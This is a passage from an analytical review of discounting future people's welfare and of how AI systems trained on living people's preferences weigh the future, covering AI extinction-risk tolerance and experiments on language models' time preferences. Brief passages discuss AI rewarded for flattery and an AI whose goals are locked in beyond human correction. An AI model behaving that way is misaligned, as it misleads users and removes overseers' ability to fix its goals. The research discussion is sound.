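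Later people also can't prevent everything that threatens them. They can build their own hospitals, but they can't reverse human extinction. This argument therefore gives us some reason to leave later people the tasks they can do themselves, but no reason to discount harms that only we can prevent. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that pure time preference hardly weakens the case for preventing extinction.

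Defenders of discounting also appeal to special duties to colleagues, fellow citizens and partners in shared projects, which tend to weaken over time. Another argument is that future people may never exist. On the strictest view, only people already alive matter, and the discount should follow the death rate, about 0.8% a year. This view implies that leaving a bomb that destroys a city in 150 years is harmless, which few people would accept. A milder view is that saving a living person matters more than creating a new one. This is a reason not to treat new lives as replacements for existing ones, but it doesn't make people who will exist anyway matter less.

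Beard and Kaczmarek think these reasons are stronger together. But ties, existence and the availability of other helpers change at different rates, and none depends only on the date. A planner who knew the facts could take each into account directly, as Cowen and Parfit recommended. A planner with too little information to do so could use a modest discount as a rough substitute, though it would be wrong wherever those reasons are absent.

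### Endless futures

Economists have raised two technical objections to setting $\delta$ at zero. One comes from results that Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965, and it concerns futures that never end. Suppose that each generation's welfare is either 1 or 0, and compare two histories:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | And so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0… |
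| History Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0… |

In two endless histories, X and Y, each generation's welfare is either 1 or 0. Y is better than X for the second generation and worse for nobody, so a ranking that is sensitive to every generation's welfare must place Y above X. But both histories contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can pair the 1s in X one to one with the 1s in Y, and do the same with the 0s. Y is therefore X with the generations in a different order, and a fully impartial ranking must treat the two as equal. So no ranking can be both fully impartial and sensitive to every generation's welfare.

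Diamond's result uses a weaker kind of impartiality, which covers only cases where a finite number of generations trade places. No ranking of all endless histories can combine even this weaker impartiality with sensitivity and continuity, where continuity means that tiny changes in welfare never make the ranking jump. Koopmans showed that any ranking that meets several plausible conditions must favour earlier generations in at least some cases. Discounting avoids the problem by giving up impartiality. At a discount rate of 1% per generation, both totals are finite and Y's is larger.

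Humanity will probably not last forever. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, it would last 1,000 years on average, and expected total welfare would be finite without any pure time preference, as long as yearly welfare has a ceiling. The expected total could still be infinite if the risk fell fast enough to leave some chance of an endless future.

A neutral planner can also compare endless histories without totaling all the welfare in each. Ramsey assumed a community that goes on forever and measured how far each moment fell short of the greatest possible enjoyment. Later economists compared running totals and preferred the history whose total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule can't rank every pair. If one history gives successive generations 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another gives them 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the lead changes with each generation. Leaving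 such pairs unranked seems less bad than giving later people less weight in all cases.

The objection also wouldn't justify the rates people actually use. A pure time preference of 0.0001% a year makes the totals finite and still gives people 10,000 years away 99% of their full weight.

### Saving too much

The other objection is that a society with no pure time preference would have to save an enormous share of its income. In the simplest growth model, all income comes from capital, which always earns the same return $r$. The Ramsey rule then makes consumption grow at $g = (r - \delta)/\eta$ on the best plan. Capital must grow at that rate too, so the share of income saved is

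$$\frac{g}{r} = \frac{r - \delta}{\eta r}$$

The table gives this share when capital earns 5%.

| Pure time preference | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 1.5$ | $\eta = 2$ | $\eta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 80% | 53% | 40% | 27% |
| 2% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

With $\delta = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, people would save everything and nobody would ever enjoy the savings. Mogensen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who arrived at a saving rate of at least two thirds and called it "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

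A small pure time preference doesn't solve this. At $\eta = 1.5$, lowering the saving rate to a quarter requires a $\delta$ of about 3% a year, which gives people living 500 years from now less than a millionth of the weight given to people today. Partiality can't justify a discount that steep. Mogensen points out that if no one's weight fell below 1/500, a large enough future population could still require great sacrifices today.

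The simple model also exaggerates the problem because it leaves out wages and new technology. In the standard model where technology drives growth, the best long-run saving rate at $\delta = 0$ is capital's share of national income divided by $\eta$. If capital earns a third of income, people should save about 33% of income at $\eta = 1$ and 17% at $\eta = 2$, which is high but not absurd.

Parfit replied that a limit on sacrifice would answer the objection more directly. We can think that no generation has to give up most of its income, however much good this would do, without thinking that later people matter less. Similarly, we can reject extreme demands to help the living poor without thinking that their suffering is less bad. Besides limiting sacrifice, a discount rate makes it easier to justify harming later people for a small gain now.

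Beard and Kaczmarek reply that efficiency alone doesn't oblige early generations to carry most of the burden. They suggest that people may fairly refuse an investment in the future if it returns less than the long-term interest rate. This has some appeal as a rule for sharing costs, but Stern's objection to relying on market returns also applies to it.

### Which neglect is a mistake

On all of these views, it is not wrong to allow for the chance that a rescue will fail, that later people will be richer, or that nobody will be alive. A Maryland respondent who expected medicine to save the 200 future people made no moral error in choosing the 100, even if the forecast was wrong. Parents may also, within limits, put their own children ahead of strangers, and nobody has to make a sacrifice that other people's actions will make useless.

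It is a mistake on every view to give no weight to people who are already alive and will certainly be affected. Some respondents in the surveys by Cropper and colleagues refused to trade present lives for any number saved ten years later. Those who believed that the later victims would otherwise die could not justify their refusal by kinship or by the possibility that those people might never exist, since most of them were already alive. Neglecting disaster preparedness that pays for itself many times over is also a mistake on any of these views, even if voters do so out of ignorance.

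Almost everyone who gives future people weight of their own considers it a mistake to discount lives at a constant rate over many centuries. Mogensen and Lloyd both reject such discounting. Even at Britain's rate of 0.5% a year, the weight given to future lives would fall below Mogensen's suggested floor after about 1,250 years if the rate stayed unchanged.

The views disagree about whether it is wrong to mildly prefer living strangers over future ones when everything else is equal. Law and colleagues found such a preference when they stated the chances of rescue. Lloyd could regard it as a duty, and Mogensen could allow it in a decision made by humanity as a whole, but temporal neutrality implies that it is an error. Neutrality has the better case here. Kinship and the presence of other helpers give no reason to favor one stranger over another just because of when they live, and the shared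 region of moral concern is a weak reason to let more people die.

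## What an AI serving only living people would do with the future

An AI system that does what living people want will act on their preference for living people over future ones, whether or not that preference is a moral error. Developers train most such systems on people's reactions. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose.

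Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat this as a problem of adding up preferences. Suppose that some way of behaving gives person $n$ a benefit $u_n$, and that this person has a weight $w_n$. An AI that serves $N$ people should then maximise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n u_n$$

The $N$ people are those who report their preferences. Pooled feedback can already give minority groups too little weight, but people born in 2150 have no term in the sum because they can't yet rate answers, vote or cancel subscriptions. The animals and possible digital minds of the next century have no term either. The welfare of all these future beings raises the total only if somebody alive now cares about it.

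Such an AI wouldn't necessarily neglect the future. If living people cared as much about strangers in 2150 as about each other, the AI would give both equal weight. Most respondents in the British survey rejected the policy that did most for their own generation. But future beings depend entirely on living people's concern for them, and they can't complain if it is too weak.

Other ways of consulting people also leave out future generations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms negotiated by all relevant stakeholders, instead of a sum of preferences. Future people can't negotiate either, so a living person would have to speak for them, as one player did in the Japanese experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the total while limiting the harm to any one group. A developer could set such a limit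 for future people, but would have to estimate their interests without asking them.

### Concern that passes from parent to child

Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, studied a society in which each generation cares about the next. In the simplest version, which Ferriere (2012), in slides also titled *Inequality and Social Discounting*, sets out, a parent's overall welfare $v_0$ is the parent's own enjoyment plus a fraction $\beta$ of the child's overall welfare:

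$$v_0 = U(c_0) + \beta v_1$$

The child's overall welfare includes concern for the grandchild, so a parent who cares about the child's welfare also cares indirectly about the grandchild. If $\beta$ is one half, the parent gives the grandchild a quarter of the weight they give themselves, and the fourth generation of descendants a sixteenth. With 30-year generations, this is a discount rate of 2.3% a year, as in Rogers's evolutionary calculation.

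Now suppose that a planner also counts later generations directly, giving the child's overall welfare a weight of $\alpha$, the grandchild's $\alpha^2$, and so on. The child's enjoyment then counts twice over, once through the parent and once directly, for a total of $\alpha + \beta$. For a generation $t$ steps ahead, the total is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{t} \alpha^s \beta^{t-s}$$

which is $(t+1)/2^t$ when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half.

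| Generations ahead | Counted only through the living | Also counted directly, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ | Also counted directly, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 2.00 |

Adding direct weights that halve with each generation makes the fourth generation's total weight five times as large. This doesn't help very distant people much, because the total weight still eventually falls by about half per generation.

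Even a small direct weight on later generations can matter a great deal in the full model, where people's needs vary by chance and only they know how great their needs are. To stop everyone from claiming to be needy, the planner must reward people who claim little now with more later. It does this most efficiently by spreading each reward or penalty over all of a family's later generations, so the effects of luck accumulate. If the planner cares only about the first generation, inequality grows without limit and everyone's consumption eventually falls towards zero. If it gives later generations any direct weight, families recover from their ancestors' bad luck, and nobody stays trapped in misery. No government can bind families for ever in this way, but the result is a reason for caution about giving that much power to an AI or planner with so few principals, meaning the people whose wishes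 it serves.

One objection is that the planner counts the child twice, first through the parent's concern and then directly. This can produce odd weights. In the last column of the table, where $\alpha = 1$, the planner counts every generation's overall welfare equally, yet the tenth generation's enjoyment gets twice the weight of the first's, only because the tenth has ancestors who care about it.

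Whether this is a mistake depends on what $v$ measures. If a parent is happier when the child thrives, the child's good fortune benefits two people, and the planner is right to count both benefits. If the parent supports the child out of duty and is no happier for it, $v$ partly measures the parent's judgement about what should happen, and the planner does count the child twice.

The planner can avoid the problem by counting only each person's own enjoyment. If weights halve each generation, the fourth generation's weight then falls back to 0.06, so the objection removes the entire gain. But the objection doesn't support serving only the living, because a planner who ignores altruism can't base later people's weight on their ancestors' concern and has to decide directly how much each generation's enjoyment matters.

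If people care about future beings only as family, those with no living ancestors fare worst. Perhaps no one alive today would think of a digital mind created in 2150 as a descendant, so it would depend on whatever impartial concern people have for such minds.

### Serving the people of one date, or whoever is alive

An AI could always serve whoever is alive, or it could keep serving the people who were alive on a single date, for instance because its makers prevented any later change to its goals. Suppose people have a pure time preference of 2% a year. An AI fixed to one date gives people living 400 years later a weight of $e^{-0.02 \times 400}$, or about 0.0003, and doesn't raise it even once they are alive. An AI that serves whoever is alive gives them full weight at that point.

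With a constant discount rate, this difference affects fewer choices than one might expect. By year 400, the fixed AI can no longer affect people's welfare in year 0. It can only choose between year 400 and later years, and like the moving AI, it gives year 401 about 2% less weight than year 400. The harm happens in year 0, when both AIs give year 400 a tiny weight. People who become principals in year 400 can't recover what earlier principals used up.

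The two AIs differ more when they serve wishes that aren't about dates. If the original principals wanted a valley left wild, the fixed AI might preserve it even when everyone alive needed the land for food. If medicine let the original principals live for centuries, the fixed AI would put them ahead of everyone born later.

They also differ when the discount rate falls with delay. Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, distinguish time-consistent preferences from time-invariant ones. Preferences are time-consistent if the best plan today is still the best plan later. They are time-invariant if they stay the same when all the dates, including the present, shift by the same amount. A person who always discounts at one constant rate has preferences with both properties. With a falling rate, the fixed AI is time-consistent and the moving AI is time-invariant. The fixed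 AI would begin planned sacrifices for the distant future on time, while the moving AI might keep postponing them to suit each new set of principals.

Locking in an AI's principals can protect distant generations, but it also makes the principals' errors permanent. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that runs the economy while growth slowly creates new dangers. If people can still correct its goals, it spends more on safety as the danger becomes clear. If its goals became permanent before anyone noticed the danger, it may never increase that spending, and human extinction becomes certain in the long run. People in 2400 may also have better moral views than we do, and an AI with permanent goals could not adopt them.

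### When the principals disagree

People discount at very different rates, which raises the question of whether serving many of them corrects the neglect. Suppose that 95% discount at 3% a year and 5% don't discount at all. An AI that adds up their preferences gives welfare $t$ years away a weight of

$$0.95\,e^{-0.03t} + 0.05$$

An AI that follows the majority just discounts at 3%.

| Years away | Weight in the sum | Effective yearly rate | Weight under majority rule |
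|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 2.8% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 2.3% | 0.050 |
| 500 | 0.050 | 0.6% | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.3% | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ |

The weight in the sum never falls below 0.05, because the patient minority never reduces its share. This minimum is 25 times the one Mogensen suggested. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) proved more generally that, under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, a group whose members each discount at a constant rate should use a declining rate for its collective decisions.

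The 0.05 depends on how the AI compares one person's preferences with another's, and people's choices alone can't show which comparison is right. The sum assumes that a patient person and an impatient person care equally about the present, so the patient person has much more at stake overall. Suppose instead that the AI gave everyone the same total influence across all dates, and that humanity lasted 10,000 years. The impatient person's weights add up to about 33 and the patient person's to 10,000. Scaling each total to 1 reduces the weight on distant years from 0.05 of the present's to about 0.0002.

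People could also exaggerate how much they care, so Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules under which nobody gains by lying. One rule is to put each kind of decision to a vote, which the patient minority always loses. Another is to pick one person at random and do what that person wants, which gives the patient minority a 5% chance of getting its way. For a single irreversible decision, such as whether to risk human extinction, future people would then have a 5% chance of full consideration and a 95% chance of almost none.

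Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied decisions about things that everyone shares. They also found that if people differ at all in their time preferences, any method that follows unanimous preferences and doesn't simply obey one person leads to inconsistent plans.

Suppose the same group can either help people in year 100 or do twice as much good in year 150. Today it gives those years weights of 0.097 and 0.061, so it prefers to wait. When year 100 arrives, a new population with the same mix of preferences gives that year full weight and year 150 a weight of 0.26. Twice 0.26 is less than 1, so the new population takes the smaller benefit immediately. An AI that kept following the original population's preferences would still wait. The inconsistency therefore arises only if the AI follows the preferences of whoever is alive at each date.

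Voting can also produce circular results, with a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. People who decide for others tend to be inconsistent too. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants who acted as social planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

Patient people may do better by trading than by voting. In the earlier saving model with $\eta = 1$, people spend a share of their wealth each year equal to their pure time preference. Suppose the patient 5% start with 5% of the wealth and have a rate of 0.1% rather than zero, at which they would never spend anything. They spend 0.1% of their wealth a year, while everyone else spends 3%. If both groups earn the same return, the patient group owns half of all wealth after about a century and 95% after about two.

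AI systems that managed each person's savings separately could make this happen even if no one cared more about the future. Impatient people would sell claims on later resources to patient people and spend the money now. Patient people would then hold more of what is left at later dates, which is also why Gollier and Zeckhauser's collective discount rate falls over time. But their heirs would also have to be patient, and later governments would have to respect their property.

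*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, distinguishes private from common consumption because trade is harder for things that nobody can own separately. Everyone shares a stable climate and human survival, so patient people who wanted to protect them against the majority's wishes would have to pay everyone else to agree.

Suppose that a safety measure takes 9 units of welfare from each living person and, for each living person, gives 100 units to people a century later. An impatient person values that benefit at 5 units and so needs 4 more in compensation. If there are 19 impatient people for each patient one, the patient person must give up about 76 units to compensate them, on top of the original 9. The patient person values the benefit at 100 units, so a deal is possible, but only if they are rich enough to give up more than eight times what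 the measure takes from them directly.

Including later generations as principals would change the result much more. Suppose that an AI's weight on each date combined the weights of everyone in every generation and fell at a constant rate. That rate couldn't be higher than the lowest rate of anyone included, because a total can't keep shrinking faster than its slowest-shrinking part. If even a few people had a rate of zero, the AI's rate would have to be zero.

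### How much risk from AI to accept

Decisions about how fast to develop AI could matter more to future beings than any others discussed here, because they may determine whether those beings exist. Growiec and Prettner's results show it is only partly true that a planner who cares more about the future will accept less risk.

They compare two futures. Without transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and humanity survives. With it, consumption may grow by 30% a year, but humanity may die out. Their discount rate covers motives besides pure time preference, including the fear of death, but a higher pure time preference would raise the rate in the same way.

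| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, $\eta = 1.5$ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction, $\eta = 1$ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction, $\eta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% |

If AI is certain to cause extinction eventually, a patient planner will accept it only if extinction comes much later than an impatient planner would require, because the patient planner gives more weight to the years lost. A planner who doesn't discount the future at all never accepts AI, since any finite future is worse than an endless one.

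Whether a more patient planner accepts more or less immediate risk depends on $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, welfare rises without limit as people get richer, so the welfare gap between a fast-growing world and a slow-growing one widens every year. A patient planner cares more about those later years and will accept a higher risk of extinction for faster growth. At $\eta = 1.5$, welfare has a ceiling that the slow-growing world also approaches, only later, so AI offers just a temporary lead. Extinction would eliminate all later welfare, and because a patient planner cares more about that loss, they will accept less risk.

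Growiec and Prettner write as if patience always raises the acceptable immediate risk, but in their figures for $\eta = 1.5$ and $\eta = 2$, it lowers that risk in most cases. They also give the acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate as 0.0028% in their text, but the probability they calculated was 0.0028, or 0.28%.

The very low acceptable risks at $\eta = 1.5$ depend heavily on how well off people are assumed to be already. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value, which puts them at 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so AI can add almost nothing. If the multiple were only ten, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be 20% at a discount rate of 3% and 5.5% at 0.2%. The patient planner is still more cautious, but the assumption about present living standards matters far more than patience.

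These calculations count everyone who would live later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks instead what would be best for people who already exist. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than people could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, their life expectancy rises when

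$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

and so whenever the risk is below 97%. People not yet born don't appear in the formula. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out and says that an overall verdict would have to consider more.

Pure time preference makes existing people more cautious in this model. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years of life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 are worth only 33, so the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. People are discounting their own later years, which lowers the value of a longer life to them but gives no weight to future beings.

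Discounting can make people prefer either a later or an earlier launch date for AI. If AI only makes life longer, discounting favours a later launch, because the extra centuries count for less while an early death counts nearly in full. If AI also makes life much better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to postpone the improvement.

How long to wait for safer AI depends even more on who counts. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts this risk by about a tenth each year. Waiting a year makes a successful launch about 2 percentage points more likely. But about 2.5% of existing people die each year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch today, so waiting also lowers existing people's average chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. With Bostrom's figures, launching after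 three or four months is best for existing people.

A planner who cares about all later generations loses little when individuals die before the launch, because others will take their place. The reason not to wait is that humanity could die out from some other cause. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would remove it, the planner should wait about 30 years and launch when the risk from AI has fallen to 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors should accept more.

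In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system.

Living people would also disagree with each other about when to launch AGI. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a forum post, compares launching now at a 50% risk of extinction with launching in 70 years at a 1% risk. Under Bostrom's assumption about lifespan, launching now gives everyone an average of 700 more years. This is the better option for a 55-year-old, who will almost certainly die before the safer launch. A five-year-old with a three-in-four chance of living another 70 years can expect over 1,000 years by waiting. But the median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and few people of that age will live to 100. If everybody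 voted only to maximise their own life expectancy, a majority would choose to launch now.

Living people probably wouldn't want an AI to simply maximise their years of life. Bostrom accepts that few would take a coin flip between immediate death and twice their remaining lifespan, and his models only partly account for this. Most people also want their children to live and the world to continue. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that concern for one's children favours launching superintelligence later, while concern for one's elderly parents favours launching it earlier, but both concerns are for people who already exist. An AI that followed everything living people want would be more cautious than one that maximised their years of life. How much more cautious would depend on how strongly they want humanity to continue after their own families are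 gone.

The AI may not serve all living people either. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to risk extinction.

### Training on immediate approval

Current training methods may favour the short term even more than users do. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on what users like in the moment and neglects later effects. A student may give a high rating to a chatbot that does their homework, but learn less from having it done for them. A lonely person may prefer an AI companion that always agrees, but find human friends harder to get on with afterwards. A rating given straight after the conversation doesn't reflect either harm.

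Denton and colleagues review other people's studies and report no new experiment. One study followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that they became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training methods aren't the only possible cause of such losses, since people can lose skills by relying on any tool that works well.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that people say they want honest and accurate AI but often reward flattery and agreement when they rate answers. Kazeev and Phan trace part of the problem to evolution, which shaped human values for short-term survival in small groups. They want developers to train AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even where users would prefer otherwise.

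These remedies would mainly protect people who already exist. Kazeev and Phan would judge an AI's competence by whether it achieves the user's goal. A system that met all four of their standards could still help a company design a legal waste dump that would start leaking in 200 years. Denton and colleagues discuss effects on society as well as individual users, but the harms they describe, such as weaker friendships and lost skills, fall on people living with AI now or soon.

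Developers can more easily train a model to account for a user's later welfare than for the welfare of future beings. They can ask users a year later whether the advice helped, and train the next model on the answers. Someone born in 2150 can't report how today's advice affected them until long after that model has gone out of use.

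## How language models themselves trade present against future

When a user asks a language model which of two charities to support, or leaves an agent to plan a project, the model's own tendencies determine whatever the user hasn't specified. Language models learn first from human writing and then from which responses people approve of, so they may have picked up the human tendency to discount the future. Researchers have tested for this by giving models the kinds of questions psychologists give people.

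### A money questionnaire for models

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby developed for people. Each of its 27 items offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum after a delay of between a week and about six months. The answers give a discount parameter, $k$, for the hyperbolic formula

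$$\text{value today} = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the later sum and $D$ is the delay in days. A higher $k$ means steeper discounting. The researchers gave the questionnaire to Claude, Gemini and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with about four and eight billion parameters. They also told the Qwen models to answer as a person dependent on heroin, because such patients discount more steeply than other people do. The last column of the table is calculated from $k$.

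| Who answered | $k$ | Value today of $100 in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | $58 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $30 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $18 |

The models discounted the future much less than the human controls, whose discounting parameter was five to eight times as high. But they still chose to wait six months only if the later payment was at least 29% to 45% larger, far more than any savings account pays. A model has no living expenses and will never receive the money, so its answers can't reflect a need for cash. They probably reflect a mix of how people choose and the advice people give each other about saving.

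Playing a heroin user raised $k$ by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, compared with a factor of about two between the human groups. The models therefore reproduced the direction and rough size of the difference, but their baseline $k$ was much lower than the humans'.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied a second method to the same 27 items. They varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find the point at which a model switched its choice. For Qwen3-4B, the median $k$ at these switching points was 0.018, which is seven times the model's questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' score.

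Asking the models to reason before answering made the results stranger. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 items, down from 26 without reasoning. On one item it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that money today is useful for immediate needs. In another case its written reasoning favoured the money today, but its final answer was to wait. When Qwen3-8B reasoned as a heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had at once, because the delay might help with impulse control. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on stories about recovery, in which patience is a virtue.

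Human answers also depend on how the question is asked, as Frederick's life-saving questions showed. But a person who took $31 now over $620 in a week would have some urgent reason, whereas Qwen3-4B had none. A single value of $k$ describes the model's choices poorly.

### Whether models have a discount curve at all

An earlier study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found more order in models' choices. It offered models either $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. The discount factors implied by these sums make up the model's discount curve.

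A hyperbolic curve fitted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and an exponential one fitted them badly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted better as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve falls slowly at long delays. But the hyperbolic fit is better evidence that GPT-4o resembles people than that it is patient, because a hyperbolic discounter can still place little value on the future. At the human controls' $k$ of 0.013 a day, for example, such a discounter would value $1,000 in five years at about $40.

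*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found no orderly discounting of the future in most of the models it tested, which came from the open Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The study varied both the delay and the premium for waiting. Anyone who discounts the future should require a larger premium for a longer delay, but Qwen3-4B required a smaller one. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception and behaved roughly as discounting predicts, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

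Differences between the studies help reconcile these results. Mazeika and colleagues left models without consistent curves out of their main analysis, so their hyperbolic fits describe only the remaining models. They also tested larger commercial models, while most of those in the later study were small. Their questions offered choices such as $1,000 or $30,000, which are easier to get right than the choices between sums like $20 and $25 that were typical of the later study. Orderly discounting may therefore appear only in more capable models, but the two studies' questions differed too much to establish this.

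Even a model with an orderly discount curve may change it in response to a prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's choices moved between prompts that encouraged it to think about the future and prompts that encouraged it to think about the present. Models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt favoured the future, but adjusted only partly to who the decision-maker was or where that person lived. This flexibility is mostly useful in an assistant, since a saver and a person facing eviction need different advice, but it also lets whoever writes the prompt partly decide how patient the model will be.

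### Inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that produce these choices. They studied a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first. The model has 36 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every piece of text. The researchers ran pairs of prompts that led to different choices, copied some of these numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed.

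This method and three others pointed to the upper half of the model, layers 17 to 35, and especially to one component in layer 24. The numbers there order time spans from seconds to centuries. When the model reaches the markers between the user's message and its own reply, it turns that ordering into a choice between the sooner and the later option.

The researchers could also change the model's choice directly. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting it made short-term answers more likely. Stronger changes made the model's writing worse. The researchers could read the model's preference most accurately at layer 26, but trying to change it there worked poorly. A model can evidently hold detailed information about time that has little influence on what it does.

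A developer might one day use this technique to check or correct how an AI weighs the future. So far it has worked in one small model on questions about money. The same layers also represent how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so they aren't specific to time.

### Questions about future people

In people, patience with money is a weak predictor of concern for others, and there is no obvious reason why the two should go together in a language model. A model's answers to moral questions therefore need to be tested separately.

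In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements from a psychological scale. Part of the scale measures impartial beneficence, the view that we should help others as much as we can, whoever they are. One statement is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere. People without philosophical training scored 3.65 on average on this part.

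Most of the models scored higher than the human average on impartial beneficence, and Marraffini and colleagues describe strong support for it as typical of language models. But the highest scores came mainly from small models, such as Google's Gemma at 6.14. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost the same as the human average, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 3.1. All of these models are several generations old.

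The benchmark describes impartiality as ignoring distance in time as well as in space. A model could still endorse donating spare money while giving less weight to people born in 2150, since everyone who benefits from the donation may be alive today. A model also gives up nothing by agreeing with a statement.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to the question. It mainly studies how training on short stories changes an AI assistant, but one of its experiments concerns the dispute between helping people now and protecting future generations. The researchers asked each model 16 open questions, 100 times each. One was whether future people matter just as much as people alive now, or whether the living deserve overwhelming priority. Another model then judged which side each answer took.

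Before any extra training, GPT-4.1 took the side of the future in 25.2% of its answers, and Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 23.3%. Many of GPT-4.1's remaining answers took neither side. Its 25.2% covers all 16 questions, not only whether future people count equally. Most of the others concern careers, forecasting, democracy or the use of very small probabilities, and someone who gives all generations equal weight could take the present-focused side on many of those.

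The models also chose between invented charities in 24 pairs, each with one charity focused on the future and one on the present. GPT-4.1 gave the future-focused charity a probability of 16.3%, and Kimi-K2.6 gave it 13.1%. In one pair, the first charity watches for new diseases, and its value, according to its description, depends on whether dangerous ones emerge. The other hands out bednets and saves a child's life for every few thousand dollars. A donor with no pure time preference could easily pick the bednets because the first charity's benefits are uncertain as well as delayed. The Maryland survey mixed delay with uncertainty in much the same way.

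Neither experiment gives a model the basic choice between a certain number of lives now and a certain number later. Such a test would be cheap to run and would need the same controls as a better survey of people. Researchers would also have to swap the order of the options, because some models pick whichever comes first.

### How easily stated views change

The main result of *Story Imprinting* casts doubt on how firmly models hold any view about future people. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character defends either the future or the present. The stories came in three versions that differed only in which universities' mugs or sweatshirts these characters had. In the first, defenders of the future had them from universities such as Yale, and defenders of the present had them from less prestigious ones. The second swapped the universities, and the third assigned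 them at random.

| GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Prestigious universities defend the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Prestigious universities defend the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |

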